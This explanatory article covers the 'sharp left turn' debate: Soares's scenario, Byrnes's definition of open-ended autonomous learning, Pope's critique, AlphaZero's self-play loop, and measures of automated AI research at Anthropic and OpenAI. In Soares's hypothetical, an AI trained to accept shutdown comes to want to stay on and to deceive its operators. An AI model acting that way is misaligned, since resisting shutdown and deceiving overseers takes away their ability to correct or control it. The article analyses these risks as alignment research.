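# The sharp left turn: a possible transition to open-ended autonomous learning in AI

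## What "sharp left turn" means

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted transition in artificial intelligence (AI) from systems that stop learning when their developers finish training them to systems that keep learning on their own, with no known limit. Today's language models are the first kind. A company trains a model, freezes it, releases it to the public and later replaces it. After a year of answering questions, the model is unchanged. The prediction is that some future AI will get better as it works, the way a mathematician does.

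"Sharp left turn" has two meanings. Nate Soares (2022) introduced the phrase in *A central AI alignment problem* to describe an event in which an AI's abilities carry over to fields far from its training but its good behaviour does not. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate that followed, uses it only for the transition to open-ended autonomous learning. Below, the term on its own has Byrnes's meaning.

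### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each word that might come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct words slightly more probable. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help with prediction, so the network learns them without anyone teaching them separately.

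Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people or from a second model that imitates people's preferences. For arithmetic and computer code, a program can check the answer. Developers use this stage to make a model more capable and to shape its behaviour, for example so that it follows instructions and refuses to help build a bomb.

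Then the weights stop changing. After that, a user can change only the text in the model's context window, which holds the request, any accompanying documents, and the model's own notes and reasoning. A model can pick up a good deal from that text, but Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the effect of a prompt ends with the task, and that a lasting improvement normally takes another training run.

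Developers freeze released models partly because training is expensive. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is that it loses its certification. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests apply only to the exact weights that were tested, so they don't cover a model whose weights have since changed.

Researchers in continual learning look for ways to teach a model new things after its first training without erasing the old ones, and *Beyond Static Models* (2026) surveys several years of such work on language models. People can still choose what the model learns, so success in continual learning would not by itself produce a system that learns on its own. Fan and colleagues went further and had a model with 27 billion weights use its own reasoning to rewrite some of them. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen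 mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The Rio Times (2026), in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, noted that every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and found no independent replication. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model does keep its successful edits and builds on them in the next round. These are early experiments, and freezing a model's weights remains the normal practice.

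A frozen model works best on material that resembles its training data. Distribution shift is a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may do badly with another's. Usually the world changes around the system. Byrnes describes a rarer case in which the learner causes the change, as when an animal species digs holes and gradually alters the soil of its own habitat. Humans have done this on a vastly greater scale, with inventions such as contraception and video games. An AI that discovered new technologies would also produce this kind of self-generated distribution shift.

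Alignment is the match between an AI system's motives and the intentions of its developers or users. Some writers define it by behaviour instead. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the gravest risks from AI, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity. The difference matters little as long as a system's behaviour in training is representative of its later behaviour, but Soares predicts that at some point it will no longer be.

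### Soares's scenario

Soares works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects some team to eventually build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training, mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world largely on its own. The AI might not need to be trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon even though natural selection had not selected them for rocket engineering. He expects the AI's alignment to prove shallow as its abilities rapidly increase.

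He illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games and simulations and finds that it readily pursues goals the staff describe in plain English. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, as practice for restraint. The staff also drill it on moral dilemmas, which it masters as easily as any other question, and they conclude that alignment was not so hard after all.

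After the AI takes the turn, OpenMind's training still keeps it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, even in the new conditions. But the training to accept shutdown no longer works. The AI now wants to stay on, and to deceive its operators where that would help. Soares's explanation, in brief, is that accurate thinking is useful everywhere, while nothing comparable pushes an AI's goals towards what its makers wanted.

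Soares distinguishes the sharp left turn from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into ever more capable versions. Self-improvement is one way the turn could happen. But humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own minds, and Soares means something closer to the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

The post offers little evidence for its view, and Soares acknowledges that at the key point he is summarizing the view instead of arguing for it. The view is also hard to test ahead of time. He expects AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so a well-behaved model today does little to change his mind, which he concedes is inconvenient. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him he is wrong, and so might AIs that pass certain thresholds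 of ability without any turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds in advance.

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already set out much of this idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human intelligence, will be lethal. Yudkowsky argues that operating at a high level of intelligence is itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up options that a less intelligent system never had. He adds that fast gains in capability may break many of the conditions for alignment at the same time. A third item on the list became the slogan of the later debate: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Soares developed that claim into a story and named it the sharp left turn.

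### Three claims in one scenario

In August 2022 four researchers took the scenario apart. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, found three main claims in it:

- **Capabilities generalize far.** An AI does well in many fields for which nobody trained it, and does well enough there to accomplish impressive things.
- **Earlier alignment methods fail during the change.** They suited the previous kind of system, and the new one gets its abilities from something new or has jumped to a qualitatively higher level.
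- **People cannot easily step in.** They may miss the change, because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention. Or they notice it and cannot repair the alignment in time.

Someone could accept that capabilities will generalize far and still think that the old alignment methods will keep working, or that people will have time to replace them. The Alignment Forum, a discussion website for alignment researchers, defines the sharp left turn in one sentence that covers the spread of capabilities and the failure of alignment, but not whether anyone could intervene.

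Suddenness is less central to this breakdown than the name suggests. Krakovna and colleagues list both suddenness and the idea that all of an AI's capabilities spread at once as optional additions that make the scenario more dangerous. A change that took several years could still fit the rest of the scenario if the old methods failed and nobody found new ones.

They also ask how capabilities could generalize so far. One of their answers is that the AI might learn outside the training process, as human culture develops alongside genetic evolution and changes much faster. For instance, it might write documents to itself, or have a memory that grows until its knowledge reaches some critical point. Byrnes later focused on a similar idea.

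### Byrnes's definition

Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, even though they had only more time to think and no new data. He calls this autonomous learning, and it is open-ended when there is no end in sight to what the learners can find out. He says it requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones and steadily building new ideas on old ones.

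Some AI has had a narrow form of autonomous learning for years. DeepMind's AlphaZero got better at chess the longer it trained against itself, because the rules of chess determine who won each game. Byrnes accepts that the same is true of programs that search for mathematical proofs and use software to check each one. Humans can also learn autonomously in law, business and military strategy, where no such checker exists. The transition that concerns Byrnes is the arrival of AI that can do so in any field.

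In a comment below the review, Byrnes explicitly defined "sharp left turn" as the transition from "no open-ended autonomous learning" to "yes open-ended autonomous learning". He was replying to a reader who had taken the term to mean something "getting out of control overnight" and was reassured by the thought that AI would improve smoothly as developers spent more on computing. Byrnes said that language models had improved over the previous six months because people had given them more layers, new data and new training methods. Humans, he argued, have much the same brains as 100,000 years ago, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any outside party upgrading them. He thought AI had not yet begun this transition.

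Byrnes keeps much of Soares's account, including humans as the model case. He also keeps the distribution shift and explains where it comes from, which is that a system that makes discoveries keeps gaining options its designers never thought of. He shares the worry that alignment will not survive such shifts, but he moves it out of the definition and treats whether an AI's good motives would last through open-ended learning as a separate question. He leans pessimistic on that question without treating it as settled. He thinks evolution is a poor guide to the details of how developers will train AGI, so he replaces it with a fable about a designer who gives human brains drives and a capacity to learn, then returns 100,000 years later to see what has become of them.

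An AI could take the sharp left turn in one sense without taking it in the other. If an AI began to learn without limit but stayed faithful to its developers, it would have taken the turn in Byrnes's sense but not in Soares's. A frozen model that could master bioengineering straight out of training, and that turned against its developers, would fit Soares's description even though it had learned nothing since its release.

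Byrnes's version has the advantage that researchers can look for the transition. They can run a system for longer without help and see whether it improves and whether the improvement lasts. They can observe only that it has not hit a ceiling so far, so any claim that the transition is complete would involve some extrapolation. Its effect on alignment is as hard to test in advance as in Soares's version. Byrnes says that observing today's models cannot resolve the matter, since they all come from before the transition.

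A sharp left turn as Byrnes defines it can be gradual, despite the name. His definition describes the states before and after the transition but doesn't specify how long it takes. It also allows for intermediate stages. Byrnes says that the public models of early 2025 lacked the capacity "to any significant degree", which implies that a later model could have it to a slight degree, or in some fields before others. He takes seriously the possibility that a single training run with a better learning algorithm will bring the whole change, but he bets on a slower transition of perhaps a couple of years and expects people to squander the time. He does find the scale of the result extreme, noting that no other species has transformed its own circumstances as fast or as wildly as humans have, and that humans are still doing it.

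### Fast takeoff is a different claim

People often confuse the sharp left turn with "fast takeoff", a rapid rise in what AI can do, because of the word "sharp". Quintin Pope does this in the best-known critique, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He uses "sharp left turn" for the burst of progress that humans made once culture let each generation build on the last, and argues that AI development has no equivalent bottleneck to remove. He allows that fast takeoff could still happen in other ways, such as through AIs that do AI research or collect new training data for themselves.

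In the replies, Pope accepted most of a reader's summary of this position but corrected the vocabulary. He would call such a surge a fast takeoff, since "sharp left turn" has further connotations, including that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Another reader used this distinction to object that Pope had addressed only speed, which is one part of the sharp left turn, and that the rest might still happen along the routes he had left open. The objection is a little unfair, since the post has a section on whether alignment methods would survive a sudden jump (Pope expects that they mostly would). But the distinction is sound, because an argument about how quickly AI will improve doesn't settle whether alignment will last, or vice versa.

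Byrnes's sense of the term should also be kept separate from fast takeoff. Developers could cause a fast takeoff by rapidly retraining ever larger models and freezing each one on release, without a sharp left turn in his sense. An AI could also begin to learn without limit but do so slowly. Four questions therefore need separate answers: what this kind of learning consists of, whether any current AI has it, how fast it could arrive, and what would follow if it did.

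## The learning loop: generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes says open-ended autonomous learning requires generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. These work as a loop, in which a learner starts each round from what it kept in the last. He finds all three in biological evolution, science, invention and a person learning a subject. In his view, the important thing about AGI is that it can start out not knowing how to do something and then figure it out, which takes all three. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a machine that knows how to do many things.

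### What each ingredient does

Generation varies what the learner already has to produce candidates, such as a mutated gene, an odd chess move or a conjecture. Without it, there would be nothing to select or accumulate. Most candidates will be bad, but this does little harm if a later step discards the bad ones. Byrnes counts passing ideas on as part of generation, because other people can't build on an idea that is never shared.

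Selection narrows the candidates to a shorter list with a higher share of true or useful ones. Without selection, nonsense accumulates. Byrnes's example is misleading AI-generated images in search results, where programs produced pictures in bulk and nobody removed the wrong ones. An AI that only generates can still be very useful if a person does the selecting. It can keep up with existing knowledge and add a little to it, but it cannot go far beyond what the person can judge.

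Accumulation stores the selected ideas so that the next round can start from them. Without it, every round would start from the same place. Pope says animals lose everything they have learned when they die, because their genes do not record it. This overstates the loss a little, since some animals teach their young. Humans save a fraction of what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, he calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, but only a huge error in them would change the conclusion.

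Byrnes criticizes Pope for focusing on how much information humans and language models can pass on, and leaving out selection and accumulation. The criticism is fair about selection but less so about accumulation, which is the core of Pope's explanation of human progress. Byrnes and Pope disagree more about whether AI already has an equivalent.

Accumulating ideas well also requires removing bad ones. A person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and in a healthy science the next edition of the textbook leaves out ideas that turned out to be wrong. Ideas can be stored in genes, on paper or in a network's weights, as long as later rounds of learning build on the corrected version.

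### Natural selection and AlphaZero

In natural selection, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes generate variations. Animals with useful variations leave more offspring, whose genes store those variations. Nobody has to understand why a variation works. But as Byrnes points out, the process takes an extraordinary amount of trial and error, so it suits only problems that allow for a huge number of failures.

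AlphaZero runs the same loop in hours. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with a neural network with random weights. They gave it the rules of chess, but no human games or advice on strategy, and had it play 44 million games against itself, a method called self-play.

For any position on the board, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before moving, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position, spending most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly. This search produces a refined set of move probabilities, which the program uses to pick its move. Random noise ensures that it also tries moves it would otherwise ignore.

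The rules supply the verdict. They determine when the game is over and what the final position is worth, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so the first term shrinks as the predictions improve. In the second term, **π** is the move probabilities from the search and **p** is the network's own. This term shrinks as the network learns to predict the search's probabilities without searching. The last term discourages very large weights (*θ*). The next games use the adjusted weights, so their searches begin with better guesses.

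After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that relies on evaluation rules written by human experts. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It had also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own. The same method worked for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says Go is so subtle that no scientist had managed to write successful rules of thumb for it.

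The learning would stop if any ingredient were missing. If the program always chose the same moves, it would repeat one game 44 million times. Without the final scores, nothing would connect the network's estimates to winning. And if the weights never changed, its play would stay as random as it was at the start.

Selection does not need a formal test, though. In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, a new version of the player replaced the best one so far only if it beat it by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped that test and kept updating a single network. The resulting program won 60 of 100 games of Go against a copy of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training.

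AlphaZero's learning was still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and no amount of chess training would have taught a network law. Skill at chess also has an upper limit, perfect play, even if no program has reached it.

### The locked-in mathematicians

Mathematics has no such ceiling. Byrnes's locked-in mathematicians generate conjectures, definitions and attempted proofs. They select among these by looking for gaps and counterexamples, arguing with each other, and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. They accumulate results on paper and in memory, so by the fourth week they can use a result from the first without proving it again.

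Nobody in the building has rules that can judge an idea the way the rules of chess score a finished game. But people built modern mathematics from scratch without proof-checking software. Byrnes credits this to discernment, his term for the ability to tell whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows.

He therefore distinguishes two kinds of selection. Judgment by evidence uses a new result from outside the learner, such as an experiment or the score of a game. Natural selection works entirely this way. In judgment by discernment, the learner uses only what it already has to check whether an idea is elegant, self-consistent, and compatible with existing knowledge and past observations. Mathematics without proof-checking software relies entirely on discernment. Most human intellectual work uses both kinds of judgment.

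AlphaZero also mixes generation and selection, in a way. It estimates how a game will end, so it can abandon a bad line of play long before checkmate, much as an experienced player can recognize a bad position at a glance. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines.

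### Fuel, engine and steering

Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because researchers need discernment to choose which experiment to run, design it and turn the results into a better theory. He says that in any field of science or engineering, some people have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. He adds that the data needed is often already in published papers but no one has analysed it properly, which he says happens all the time in his own neuroscience research. He gives no figures for either observation, though many researchers will probably recognise both.

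A thought experiment in the discussion below Pope's post illustrates a similar point about steering. Suppose you have a week to devise a good new AI experiment. You can read papers in random order at exactly one second per word, or you can follow whatever looks promising, reread the confusing parts and stop to think. Almost anyone would get further the second way. The other participant agreed, but doubted that the example was very relevant to AI at the time, which still gained more from training to predict huge amounts of text than from anything resembling free study. He also argued that autonomous learning is nothing special unless the supply of data runs out. His argument is reasonable for knowledge that people have already written down, but there is no text to train on for a theorem nobody has thought of yet.

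Byrnes adds that discernment improves with practice. People who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even if no outside authority marks their work. He calls discernment "a bit like an internal loss function", meaning that, like the formula in AlphaZero's training, it gives the learner a direction in which to improve. A person may feel confused and dissatisfied for a long time and then recognize the right idea when they see it.

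He takes much of this from a blogger called JonahS, who distinguishes quickness at spotting patterns from what he calls aesthetic discernment. The main example is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics yet described himself as clumsy, even oafish, compared with his quicker colleagues. A few mathematicians' biographies suggest that someone can judge ideas well without producing them quickly, though they can't establish that these are two separate talents.

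The claim about practice goes beyond what AlphaZero shows. AlphaZero's judgment of positions improved because millions of games ended in a definite result. Byrnes says the mathematicians improve without such results, but he doesn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that as knowledge grows, there are more facts that a bad idea could contradict. A wrong conjecture in a young field may not conflict with anything known, but in a mature field it probably will. This only works if the existing knowledge is mostly right, because accumulated mistakes can make a true idea seem implausible.

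### Pope's simpler condition

In the same discussion, Pope sets a weaker condition. He writes that autonomous learning requires a "generator-discriminator gap", meaning that the learner must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Many people who could never write a good melody can recognize one, so by Pope's condition they could learn from their own attempts. He thinks both AlphaZero and the mathematicians meet the condition, since it is easier to verify a win or a proof than to produce one.

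Byrnes replies that this account is incomplete because discernment can improve. Pope had allowed for that, writing that language models could learn by themselves "up to the limit of their discrimination ability", which might itself rise as they got better at generating. The two differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference is important because learning eventually stops if the ability to judge stays fixed, whereas there may be no obvious stopping point if it rises along with everything else.

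They disagree more sharply about data. Pope expects limits to how far an AI can improve its own training material without running new experiments, and thinks it will struggle to become competent in a new field without collecting data from that field. He says human theory is also limited without experiments. In his example, an AI overcomes the limit by gathering and analysing new biological data much faster than human scientists do.

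Byrnes calls it nonsense to treat data as the bottleneck and ignore discernment. He argues that if Pope were right, one could measure how far an AI had moved beyond human knowledge by counting its laboratory datasets and the computation used in its training runs. This is a valid objection to the view that data alone determines progress, but Pope claims only that data limits it. Byrnes's own comparison with an engine, which can't run without fuel, supports that claim.

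Another participant in that discussion gave a numerical example of this limit. A human takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. Either experiment then runs for three weeks, so the AI has only about twice as many successes per day as the human. The example assumes that each runs one experiment at a time, and it covers only fields in which every step needs a new experimental result, unlike mathematics, where there may be no wait.

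### How mistakes build up

An invented example shows why the quality of selection matters so much once ideas build on each other. Suppose a learner produces 100 ideas per round, and 5 are good in the first round. A strict selector and a loose one would both keep 80% of the good ideas, which is 4, but they differ in how many of the 95 bad ideas they keep by mistake. The strict selector keeps 2% of them, or about 2, so roughly 68% of the ideas it stores are good. The loose selector keeps 20%, or 19, so only about 17% of the ideas it stores are good.

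For the second round, we assume each new idea builds on one stored idea picked at random. The new idea has a 10% chance of being good if the stored idea is good, and no chance if it is bad. The figures below are averages, so they include fractions of ideas.

| | Strict selector (keeps 2% of bad ideas) | Loose selector (keeps 20% of bad ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: good ideas stored | 4 | 4 |
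| Round 1: bad ideas stored | 1.9 | 19 |
| Good share of the store | 68% | 17% |
| Round 2: good ideas among 100 new ones | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Round 2: good ideas added to the store | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Round 2: bad ideas added to the store | 1.9 | 19.7 |
| Good share of the whole store | 71% | 12% |

The learner's ideas get better from the first round to the second with the strict selector and worse with the loose one, even though the selector is the same in both rounds. Over many more rounds, the share of good ideas in the strict learner's store would level off at about 77%, while the loose learner's would sink towards zero. Under these assumptions, the tipping point is a selector that keeps 8% of the bad ideas.

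In the first round, the loose selector more than triples the share of good ideas, from 5% to 17%, so it meets Pope's condition, and a learner that used it only once would benefit. It fails when the learner has to build on the results, though this depends on how much a bad idea harms the ideas built on it. If a new idea built on a bad one still had its original 5% chance of being good, the share of good ideas in the loose learner's store would rise slightly in the second round, to about 19%. Real fields presumably fall between the two assumptions.

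In the same example, better discernment could repair the loose learner's store. Suppose that after the first round the learner acquires the strict selector's judgment and applies it to the 23 ideas it has already stored. It would keep 3.2 of the 4 good ones and about 0.4 of the 19 bad ones, raising the share of good ideas from 17% to 89%. These figures optimistically assume that the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Still, the example explains why Byrnes cares about a learner's ability to go back and delete. If the learner could only add ideas, the old mistakes would stay in the store and keep producing bad ones.

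### Fields without clear tests

Byrnes imagines a sceptic who denies that humans have much discernment. The sceptic says that moral philosophy, economics, military strategy, law and business are a mess and have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Any improvement, in the sceptic's view, comes from real-world failure, as when armies give up old strategies after catastrophic defeats or bad companies go bankrupt.

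A reader of the review offered religion as a better example for the sceptic. Religions have changed constantly, and their practices range from human sacrifice to sweeping the path to avoid stepping on insects. Yet the best predictor of people's religion is the one they were born into, which suggests that discernment has little influence on which religion they follow.

Byrnes thinks the objection is partly right but greatly overstated. He also considers it irrelevant to the sharp left turn, because an AI could run the whole loop using evidence, discernment or any mix of the two. If the sceptic is right, an AI would learn more slowly wherever evidence is scarce or expensive, but it could still learn without limit in engineering or biology, where it can run tests.

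He also suggests why such fields get stuck even when some people in them judge well. Where evidence is available, the people with the best discernment often work out the answer early, from hints, and then collect more and more direct evidence until their colleagues have to give in. Philosophers have nothing comparable to settle a dispute, so bad ideas survive. They also can't agree on who the bad philosophers are, so bad philosophers may rise to senior posts and hire others like themselves. On this account, a field can select ideas loosely even if some of its members select strictly.

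Mathematics is the best evidence against the sceptic, since people made progress in it for centuries without experiments or software to check their proofs. But it is an unusually favourable case, because any trained reader can go through a proof line by line and find the faulty step, while an argument about justice or monetary policy has no faulty step that everyone will recognize. The example shows that discernment can sustain open-ended learning in at least one field, which is not enough to establish Byrnes's broader claim that human discernment works in any domain. The sceptic may still be right about law or moral philosophy.

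## How the transition differs from scaling and from automated AI research

AI has improved quickly for years without the learning loop. Developers build larger models or find better ways to train them, and each new model replaces the previous one. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Byrnes treats both scaling and automated AI research as different in kind from open-ended autonomous learning, and he explains the difference by asking what each would have looked like in human history.

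| | Scaling | Automated AI research | Open-ended autonomous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The number of weights, or the amount of data or computation | The code, data and training methods behind the next model | What the system knows and can do |
| Who supplies the change | Developers | AI systems that do researchers' work, so far under human direction | The system itself, by running for longer |
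| Does the same system get better? | No, a larger model replaces it | Usually not, a successor replaces it | Yes |
| Human counterpart | Someone gives humans larger brains | Early humans breed or engineer cleverer descendants | Humans with unchanged brains go from stone tools to nuclear weapons |

### The genome as code

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that developers write to train and run an AI that plays *Pac-Man*. The code describes a network and a procedure for training it, but not how to play well. The genome describes how to grow a brain that can learn, but not most of what the person will come to know. A lifetime's learning corresponds to the training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained player. Evolution has only a small part in this analogy, as an automatic search that the developers run to find good values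 for a few settings in the code.

Byrnes points out that humans advanced without the equivalent of either scaling or automated AI research. In this analogy, human genes are the code, and they have changed little in 100,000 years. Scaling would have meant someone rewriting that code to produce a larger brain, while automated AI research would have meant early humans rewriting it themselves, through selective breeding or biotechnology.

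One weakness of the analogy is that people keep learning until they die, whereas a language model's training normally ends before it is deployed. A deployed model with fixed weights has no human counterpart, except perhaps a person who can't form new memories.

### How companies measure automated AI research

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI that improves AI, but people use the term for very different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines it as AI that repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors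 with minimal human guidance, and reports that the industry has not yet reached that point. In September 2026, two leading AI companies published figures on their progress.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates the automation of the company's research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, people do everything. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

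Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

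OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

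By OpenAI's measure, its agents (AI programs that work through a task in many steps) were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on a failed attempt counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

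People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. In the learning loop, agents do much of the generation and run many of the tests, but people still do an important part of the selection.

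Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that access to such evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

Staff surveys are another weak source. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions, and it said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October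 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Research without learning on the job

Even perfectly accurate figures on automated AI research would not show that any model learns in an open-ended way. If AI did all the research at a company, a frozen model could design and train its successor, which would then replace it and do the same. Anthropic's index would put all the work at AL5, even though each model would know no more on its last day of work than on its first. Conversely, an AI that taught itself medicine for years would add nothing to the index if nobody used it to build AI.

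The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about learning. Even if no model improved by doing the work, the figure could have risen because Anthropic's staff switched to a better model, gave it better tools or trusted it with more work. The index does not separate these explanations.

It is less clear whether a company could keep up fully automated research for long without open-ended learning. AI research already has well-developed concepts, and many improvements may require only applying them patiently and running tests to see what works. Frozen models could do much of this. But they might get stuck if progress soon came to depend on concepts that nobody had thought of when the models were trained. In that case, years of progress at AL5 would be good evidence that something in the company was doing open-ended learning, even if no individual model was.

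### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues show that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and research may have to wait for something that AI can't supply. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that if machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

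They ask instead when progress would accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human labour and the computation for training, stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model includes algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. It also includes capability, or what the models can do. Efficiency raises capability, and more capable models help researchers find further gains in efficiency. Acceleration requires that

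*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency directly speeds up discovery, because researchers build on earlier results. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has taken ever more research. A 1% rise in efficiency also raises capability by *c* per cent, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by *b* per cent, so AI's contribution to its own development is *b* × *c*.

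To estimate whether AI meets this condition today, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For that gain to produce another 1% gain, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive, because 0.065 × 15% is roughly 1%.

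They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has in fact added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1% gain eventually leads to another 0.6%, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI more than doubles the effect of the original improvement, but the extra gains shrink, so the acceleration does not sustain itself.

This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains ranging from 1.4 times in a METR survey of technical workers to roughly 4 times at Anthropic. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using the tenfold figure and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which today's 9% would exceed. They call their calibration very rough and see ample evidence that the 9% has been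 rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

If it did begin, it could still run into a bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computation for that process to zero, the total would only halve. People can be a bottleneck too. The Decoder reports that human code review already limits the pace at Anthropic.

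Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimizing algorithms but improves much less at other work. They think this is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks. This would be narrower than the transition Byrnes has in mind, in which AI could learn in any field.

Their threshold is also stricter than open-ended learning requires, because it concerns acceleration. In the simplest version of the model, if the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of efficiency, *A*, then *A* equals *t*²/4 after a time *t*, in suitable units. Its proportional growth rate is 2/*t*, which keeps falling, so there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but *A* never stops rising. A company's AI systems could therefore stay below the threshold for ever and still improve without limit, as long as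 there was no ceiling.

### How far "unrelated" holds

In a comment below his review, Byrnes calls autonomous learning "a different axis" of improvement, "unrelated" to scaling and to automated AI research, at least as people who work on language models typically picture it. This is correct as a point about definitions, since any one of the three can happen without the other two, but it is too strong as a claim about causes.

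If a better learning algorithm sets off the transition, as Byrnes thinks it might, automated AI research could discover that algorithm. But automation may help less with this than Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work most where results are easy to verify, such as making existing models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. A new learning algorithm would probably be hard to verify, because the only convincing test is to run it for a long time and see whether it keeps improving.

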